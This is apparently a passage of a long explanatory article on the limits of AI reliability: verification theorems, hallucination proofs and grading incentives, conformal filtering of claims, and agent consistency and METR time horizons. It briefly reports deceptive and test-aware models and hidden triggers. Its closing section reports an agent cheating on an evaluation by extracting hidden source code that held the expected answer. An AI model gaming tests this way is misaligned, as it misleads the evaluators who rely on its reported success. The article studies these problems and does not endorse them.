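Two other papers start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) concludes that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But people can write any program in a general programming language, and most of the programs they write are still fairly predictable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that some harmful requests will always evade a chatbot's filters, but the unprovable statements in its proof are about the length of the programs that could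 produce a request, not whether the request is harmful.

### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but point out that it is about arbitrary programs. They propose to start with a few components that people have proved to have the desired property, and to combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an unlimited number of systems that are all proved to have the property. They also want every system to halt after a finite number of steps.

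A standard neural network satisfies the second condition because it performs a limited number of simple operations for each input. A chatbot built on one also halts if the airline caps the length of its replies. An agent that writes and runs its own programs might not halt, but its developers can set a time limit. The halting requirement is therefore a minor restriction. It excludes tasks that could go on forever, such as searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but people eventually give up on those anyway.

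A program that halts can still give a wrong answer, so Melo and colleagues add a judge, a program that checks whether a proposed output is acceptable for the input. If it is not, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The system's output therefore always satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network inside the system. The airline's payment gate works in much the same way.

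Most of the loss of generality comes from the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty, and that default outputs may make the system less accurate. A judge for refunds can compare a payment with the fare rules, but no one can write an exact judge of whether medical advice is good. The method also requires an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can reply "Please contact our staff", but an aircraft's controls can't stop responding during a landing. A chatbot that always gave the default reply would satisfy the judge, so the guarantee covers only the absence of certain errors, and usefulness has to be tested separately.

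Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a program can check one fixed, finite system. But he objects, citing a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, that no program can decide for every safety requirement whether it holds in all possible finite systems. An airline that runs one chatbot on known servers doesn't need such a broad guarantee. The objection matters more if the supplier keeps replacing the model, because each new version needs its own check.

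### Finite systems that are too large to check

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle the halting problem is solvable for it. A closed program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. A checker could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state.

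This is infeasible for all but the smallest programs, because even 34 bytes of memory, about enough for half a line of text, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a cleverer checker can't always avoid a long computation. A short program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted. A checker that is always right about what every program does within a time limit therefore needs, for some programs, roughly as long as the limit itself. A checker that is faster on every program must make mistakes or leave some cases undecided.

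These theorems describe worst cases, and many programs are easy to check whatever their size. If a program has no access to payments, a checker can rule out a forbidden payment without tracing the program's steps. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never gave a false verdict certified 98.2% of them as safe. Designers can also block forbidden actions instead of predicting them. A payment gate stops a forbidden refund when the agent attempts it, so the airline doesn't need to know in advance whether the agent will try.

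For a large language model, size is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability. If its weights are fixed and the length of its inputs and replies is capped, its behaviour is decidable in principle. But its weights come from training, not from combining components with proven properties, so the model has none of the structure that Melo and colleagues rely on to avoid an exhaustive search. Better methods might find useful structure in trained networks, and no theorem discussed here rules this out.

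### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan, who wrote the Scientific American essay about a model that lies only once it has power, argues for a different limit, which unlimited computing power would not remove. However many tests developers add, their observations will fit both a good rule and one that turns bad later.

Gumbau Mezquita gives a mathematical version. Suppose all possible questions are numbered and developers test a model on the first 100. The model could answer those correctly and every later question wrongly. If the developers extend the test to 101 questions, a new version of the model could pass it and fail from question 102 onwards. However many questions they add, a version of the model could get a perfect score and still be wrong on nearly all possible questions.

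The example depends on the model failing only where the developers don't look. If they drew their test questions at random from those that customers ask, a model that was wrong about most of them would almost certainly fail the test. Arvan's argument therefore doesn't undermine a statistical guarantee under fixed conditions, but it does undermine any attempt to extend it to conditions the sample didn't cover, such as a world in which the model has gained power.

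One reply is that this is the general problem of induction and isn't specific to AI. David Hume observed that past regularities never logically guarantee future ones. Nelson Goodman added that every green emerald found so far also fits the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Brcic and Yampolskiy connect both puzzles to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on average. People still trust bridges and medicines because they have good reasons not to consider every possible rule equally likely.

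This reply shows that Arvan's argument can't single out AI or make testing worthless, but not that AI is as predictable as a bridge. Engineers can use a theory of materials to work out which changes in load or temperature matter, whereas OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges that no satisfactory theory predicts how a trained model will behave in new situations. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, while emeralds don't change colour because someone is examining them. Both facts make the rule that turns bad later more plausible for a model than for a gemstone, though how much more is an empirical question the argument doesn't answer.

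The other reply is that developers can inspect a model's internals as well as its answers. They have all of its weights, and two models of the same design that would behave differently must have different weights, even if all their past answers agree. A proof is also finite evidence, but it can cover every input, including untested ones. Such a proof can exist for a small network with an exact specification. Where it does, Arvan's argument fails, because the proof rules out every rule that turns bad within the operating conditions.

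Most of what the second reply proposes can't yet be done for large models. Researchers might learn to recognise the mechanism behind one kind of deception and confirm that a model lacks it, but that would not rule out mechanisms they had never seen. They would again be generalising from a limited sample, this time of mechanisms. Inspecting a model could still give far better evidence than its answers alone, because a hidden trigger might be visible in the weights long before anything sets it off. If the model can store memories or keep learning after release, its developers would also have to inspect what it stores or learns.

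## False statements by language models

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers have proved that for every language model there is some imaginable world in which it hallucinates, and that a newly trained model has to guess at facts its training text never mentioned. Neither result rules out making false statements rare, or building a model that declines to answer instead of guessing. Developers can also guarantee a limit on the average share of wrong answers, but only for questions like those they have already checked, and often by deleting much of what the model wrote.

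### A world in which every model errs

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. They avoid having to define truth by imagining a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating in that world if it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, the technique that also settles the halting problem. Number all the models and all the questions, and write each model's answers in a row. Then choose the correct answers so that question 1 contradicts model 1, question 2 contradicts model 2, and so on. If the questions ask for a number of days, adding one day is enough:

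| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **30** | 60 | 90 |
| Model 2 | 30 | **60** | 60 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 60 | **30** |
| Correct answer | 31 | 61 | 31 |

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one question. The list can be infinite, provided a program can generate it. A model gets a new row after each training example, so further training only produces another model that is wrong somewhere. Xu and colleagues then make each model wrong on infinitely many questions, by supposing that the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later one.

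The argument's weakness is that Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after looking at the models' answers. In reality, an airline's refund deadline stays the same whatever its chatbot says. Xu and colleagues have shown only that no such list of models can cope with every possible set of correct answers, not that models must fail on the answers that are actually correct. Their result therefore doesn't establish that hallucination is inevitable in reality, even if, as they argue, their formal world is part of the real one. Even in that formal world, some program outside the list gets everything right, because a computer can calculate the correct answers.

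Xu and colleagues also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers makes no errors, and the theorem about individual models doesn't cover those that receive information from outside their training examples, such as a chatbot that looks up the airline's current fare rules in a database.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They object that the probability of a wrong answer depends on how often each question is asked, not just on how many questions the model gets wrong. Suppose customers ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but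 it gives a wrong answer less than one time in a million.

They then prove that some training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero, whatever the correct answers are. The method needs enough training examples with correct answers, and the questions in them must come from the same mix as the questions people ask later. The proof uses a program that memorises every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly everything that people ask.

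The number of examples required is enormous, because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires more examples than that to cover questions of this length. Suzuki and colleagues show that no training method can do much better without some assumption about language. They use the memoriser only to show that when a real model hallucinates, the cause lies in its data or its training method, not in diagonalisation. This is a good answer to the claim that reliable models are impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

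The assumption about where questions come from is also essential. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a program that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. The program may make infinitely many errors, as long as their rate stays within a limit. Raising the limit makes more collections of languages learnable, but for some collections an adversary can prevent any program from ever producing a correct string. Allowing some errors therefore does not guarantee that a low error rate is achievable.

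### Tasks that need too many steps

Vishal Sikka's doubts about AI agents rest on a different limit, the amount of calculation a model performs. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) found that a small Llama model carries out about 109 billion operations on any prompt of 17 word-pieces, whether it is about renewable energy or an equation. For longer prompts, the number grows roughly with the square of the length. They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a task needs more steps than the model carries out on the prompt.

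Some tasks exceed any such limit. For example, no model can list all of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 characters made from two letters. But no person or conventional computer can either, so this doesn't make language models less reliable than the alternatives.

Sikka and Sikka's more practical examples are less convincing. One is multiplying two square tables of numbers, which takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the usual method if each table has n rows. But the prompt has to contain both tables, and the number of operations a model performs grows with the square of the prompt's length. Two tables with 100 rows and 100 columns hold 20,000 numbers, and the square of 20,000 is 400 million, far more than the million multiplications required. The model may still get the product wrong, but not because it performs too few operations. Another example is checking that a route through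 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing about 10<sup>17</sup> routes. That is true only if the checker tries every route. A method that Held and Karp published in 1962 needs about 400 million steps.

A model can also calculate for longer by writing out its reasoning, because it performs another round of calculation for each word-piece it writes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning removes the limit, because each step is still a limited calculation and models can't write enough steps for many complex tasks. They present this as an intuition and leave the analysis to later work. They also accept that several models working together can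 do more than a single model. An agent can go further by writing a conventional program and running it for as long as necessary.

Their theorem also depends on a broad definition of hallucination, which includes a correct answer if the model didn't carry out the task properly. On the usual definition, a model can avoid hallucinating by admitting that a problem is too hard. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid answer to a request to decrypt a message that no computer could decrypt in a reasonable time. The limit also doesn't apply to Moffatt's question to Air Canada, which the chatbot could have answered by repeating one sentence from a web page.

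### Why models guess at birthdays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, offer an explanation for errors on questions that need hardly any calculation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none.

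To do this, they compare writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and the other half are random errors. A base model can take this test if an examiner counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

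*share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share of the test it gets wrong − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration*

Miscalibration is the gap between how often a model generates the statements it assigns a high probability and how often those statements occur in the training source. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

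Suppose the training text never mentions Maria's birthday, so a base model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as invalid, including the right one, and gets the valid half of the test wrong. Its miscalibration is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. When this model names a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

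The minimum is close to zero for spelling, because a good model easily distinguishes a correctly spelled word from a random error. The DEEPSEEK mistake was also avoidable, since the better model did not make it. Birthdays are different because they follow no pattern that a model could learn from other birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many facts like Maria's birthday there are. Suppose the training text states a birthday a million times, and 200,000 of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone whose birthday the text hasn't given is then about 20%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many names have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The base model has to guess those people's birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to hallucinate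 on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The facts that the model has read only once are used to estimate how many it has never seen. This doesn't mean that the model forgets what it has read only once. The proven minimum is lower than 20% because the theorem subtracts an allowance for chance. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is just under 8% with a million statements and about 18% with 100 million.

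The results depend on what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the training source can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper lets the researcher decide which statements are errors, but assumes that the training text contains none of them. Real text contains many errors, and models repeat some, so actual error rates may be higher than the minimum.

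An airline knows its refund rule and can give it to the chatbot with every question, so the argument about Maria's birthday has little bearing on whether a company can make its chatbot reliable about company rules. The argument matters much more for a general-purpose chatbot, which people ask about obscure facts that no one has supplied.

### When a model should decline

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all models must hallucinate. A developer could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a list of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else. The formula allows this because such a system is badly calibrated. If a model always replies "I don't know" to questions about Maria's birthday, but the training source nearly always gives dates, the miscalibration is close to 100% and cancels the rest of the minimum.

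This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who hold that any model that answers questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. The calculator answers new questions, and it would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is 12. But Xu and colleagues require a model to be right in all possible worlds, while Kalai and colleagues require it to be right only in the actual one, which is what users need.

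However, declining to answer limits what a model can say. Kalai and colleagues cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Models also decline to answer less often than they should because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess at Maria's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing a hallucination.

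"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model should say "I don't know". On average, an answer with a 75% chance of being right scores zero, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.6.

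An airline could set the threshold based on its costs. If a wrong answer about refunds costs it nine times as much as a correct one saves, its chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues don't expect general tests to reflect the harm in each application. They want the threshold stated in the test instructions so that developers can agree on the grading and one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it declines to answer.

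This rule rewards honesty about uncertainty but does not guarantee reliability, because it works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training. Giving the model a search engine reduces errors, but under ordinary grading the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

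### Measured error rates

In December 2024, the best models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Models have since improved. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but still hallucinates.

A newer result shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy any model had reached on the test. The site also gives a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. This is presumably a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.

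On that reading, out of every 100 questions GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 38 wrongly, and declined about 5. At a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it would score 57 − 3 × 38, or −57 points. A chatbot that declined every question would score zero. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5.5 would score 19. Whether it is better than a chatbot that declines every question therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

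These figures don't show how often GPT-5.5 is wrong in ordinary use, where people ask different questions and can let the model search the web. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.5's low rate of declining to answer is what Kalai and colleagues would predict for a model that developers had selected for accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their argument published in Nature, notes that hallucinations persist in leading models despite search tools and methods that check answers for consistency.

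A more informative test would ask the same questions several times with different instructions about when to decline. The code released with the Nature paper, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, does this with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models. An airline could run the same kind of test on its own customers' questions. If it raised the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% and the chatbot still answered as many questions and made as many errors, the airline would know that instructions alone could not control how cautiously the chatbot answered.

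Fewer errors don't always mean less harm. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking answers once AI is right often enough, and that the remaining errors are harder to notice because they sound convincing. If a chatbot's errors fall by half but customers check a quarter as many of its answers, they may miss more errors than before.

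### Deleting uncertain claims

A developer who can't prevent a model from writing falsehoods may still be able to remove enough of them to meet a stated target. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a limit for new ones. The technique doesn't require knowing how the model works.

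Their system first has GPT-4 answer a question and split the answer into separate claims. It then scores how likely each claim is to be true. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. The system deletes claims that score below a cut-off and merges the rest into a shorter answer. For example, it removed the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his work for The Globe and Mail.

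The guarantee comes from how the system sets the cut-off. Suppose the airline's staff have marked every claim in the chatbot's answers to 99 past questions as true or false. For each answer, a program finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. This cut-off is the answer's calibration score. The score is very low for an answer with no false claims and high for one with a confidently stated false claim.

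The airline wants at most 10% of the shortened answers to contain a false claim. It sorts the 99 calibration scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off for all new answers. If a new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its calibration score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the cut-off removes every false claim. This holds even if the scores are poor guides to the truth, but poor scores make the system delete more true claims.

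Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the first 50 questions from each of three datasets. They marked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in paid annotators' work in earlier studies. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the system deleted around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the system deleted about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the gain was similar, but the system deleted only about a tenth of the claims.

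The 90% is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't apply to each answer or topic. Suppose one customer in ten asks about bereavement fares. The chatbot could reach 90% overall with 95% of its answers right on other subjects and only 45% right on bereavement fares. That guarantee would give someone in Moffatt's position little protection. The airline could calibrate separately for bereavement fares, but it would need enough marked examples on that topic.

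The figure is also an average over the possible calibration sets, and the airline has only one. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half of their questions and tested on the other half. The results met the target on average, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They expect this variation to shrink with larger sets. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, such as when the airline changes its fares.

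The guarantee doesn't cover usefulness either, since an empty answer always passes. An answer that tells customers they can claim a reduced fare would also pass without the sentence about applying before they travel.

An error rate of 10% would also be too high for many businesses. To guarantee at most 1 wrong answer in 1,000 by this method, the airline would need at least 999 marked examples. With exactly 999, the cut-off would be the highest calibration score, so a single falsehood that the chatbot repeated in every answer would force the system to delete nearly everything the chatbot wrote.

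## AI agents given the same task repeatedly

An AI agent that completes a task once may fail when given the same task again, and developers have reduced this inconsistency much more slowly than the average error rate. Agents now complete some software tasks that take people two working days, but only about half the time. If recent trends continued, it would take roughly three to five years for agents to reach a 99.9% success rate on such tasks, though nobody has measured whether the trends hold at such high success rates. Researchers have had a language model complete a million steps without error by taking a vote among its repeated answers at each step. This method works only if people know how to split the task into steps and the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

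### Five attempts at each task

An airline that lets an agent pay refunds needs to know whether the agent would treat the same request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with agents running on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The study left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

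Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. The remaining differences between attempts came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. The agents also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with dates and field names in other formats, and with tools made to fail 20% of the time.

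The researchers scored consistency separately from three other aspects of reliability. An agent is robust if it still succeeds when a customer words a request differently or a database briefly stops responding. It is predictable if its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. It is safe, in their narrow sense, if it rarely breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and causes little harm when it does.

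If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 90% gives (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent with that success rate would succeed in all of five attempts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

An agent that wrongly refuses the same refund every time is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't mean the agent works well. But the airline can find that error with a single test. An agent that approves the refund in three attempts out of five scores 0.04, and it may pass the test and then refuse the next customer with the same claim.

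Five attempts are too few to measure this precisely, and the scores make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time in the long run should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average because some sets of five attempts are lopsided by chance.

### Consistency has barely improved

Over the two years, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

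The newest models did improve noticeably in two ways. They broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, although they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount, the most common violation for every model. They were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

Calibration alone isn't enough for the airline to decide which requests to pass to its staff. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence scores separated successes from failures better than earlier models' scores did on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

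Consistency remained low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between attempts. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most still worked well when tools failed or data formats changed. Many were more sensitive to rewording of the task, which is a problem for an airline because customers word the same request differently.

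The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, so even success in all 130 attempts would have shown little about how an agent would handle other customers' requests.

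Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because current agents are far from perfect. They accept the objection that an agent capable enough to always succeed would also be consistent, and so would need no such measure. The formula for consistency shows how quickly this objection gains force as accuracy rises. At an average accuracy of 70%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 90% accuracy, consistency is at least 0.64, and at 99% it is at least 0.96.

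Greater capability would therefore make agents consistent on the tasks in the test, but not necessarily robust. An agent could score 99% with the test's wording but much lower when a customer words the same tasks differently. A few of the errors in the remaining 1% could also be severe.

### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known evidence on how fast agents' success rates are rising comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each agent attempt every task about six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate on a task from the time people needed to complete it.

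METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two time horizons for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes humans. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

A success rate of 50% can mean that an agent completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. METR found a mixture of the two. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

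In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace, and METR expects the same for higher success rates, though it hasn't measured those horizons.

### A constant risk of failure

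Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for estimating those higher horizons. He assumed that for each minute a task would take a human, an agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

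One reason to expect this is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing at any of them ruins the whole. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power of *t*/*T*. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is then

*T* × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives about 5 hours at a success rate of 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%. An airline that could tolerate one failure in 1,000 would therefore have to limit this agent to tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half.

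Under this model, the agent would complete 16-hour tasks 99.9% of the time in roughly 38 months if its horizon doubles every four months. Its 99.9% horizon would have to grow from 83 seconds to 16 hours, a factor of about 693, which takes 9.4 doublings. Each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, would take another 13 months. This is encouraging for optimists, because exponential growth would keep adding nines at a steady pace without any new theory of how AI models work.

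### Why the forecast is uncertain

Ord's formula predicts a longer 80% horizon than METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the formula is further off.

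By then Ord had given up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. The Weibull curve replaces *t*/*T* in the formula with *t*/*T* raised to a power called the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard rate. With a lower shape, success falls off faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Hamilton found a shape of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

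For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two curves give very different answers at high success rates:

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% success, which lies between the two predictions. On the Weibull curve, reaching 99.9% success on 16-hour tasks would take about 63 months instead of 38. Counting from May 2026, that moves the date from mid-2029 to the second half of 2031.

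Neither date deserves much trust. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right, so he considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". All of these curves agree fairly well near 50%, where there are many results, but diverge where there are few.

A 99% horizon would be hard to measure directly because, as METR explains, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2 tasks in 100 had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. The errors in almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks suggest that this worry is realistic.

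### Hard tasks or bad luck

Hamilton's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. This could explain why an agent seems to become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its hazard rate is constant within each task. As tasks get longer, its success rate falls quickly at first because it fails at the hard ones. Among long tasks it completes only easy ones, so its success rate then falls slowly. The average curve has a shape parameter below 1 even though the hazard rate never changed during any task.

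Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't show how the hazard rate changes within tasks, because a rising, constant or falling rate can produce the same curve. Repeating the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, and long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, an agent should complete the same one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a two-hour task once.

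In METR's data, two successes in a row were more common than that. For the typical leading model in the newer of two data releases, completing a one-hour task twice was about as likely as completing an 86-minute task once. Zhao found no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older release, the evidence points the other way.

That conclusion relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the difficulty of tasks doesn't depend on their length. In the newer release, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed completing, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten leading models. As a better experiment, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths.

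Many failures recur on particular tasks, which is useful for the airline to know. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's attempts at a METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because METR's tasks range from very short to very long, so many of them are far too easy or far too hard for any given agent.

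The airline could therefore test an agent several times on each kind of request and let it handle only the kinds it always completes. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to have a 50% chance of completing all of four attempts rather than a single one. On average they must be about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which is a modest reduction. However, four successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds more than 47% of the time.

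### Newer measurements

By late 2026, METR had difficulty measuring the best models. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating attempts as successes. Counting them would overstate the model's reliability, because an agent that cheats to get the right result hasn't done what people required.

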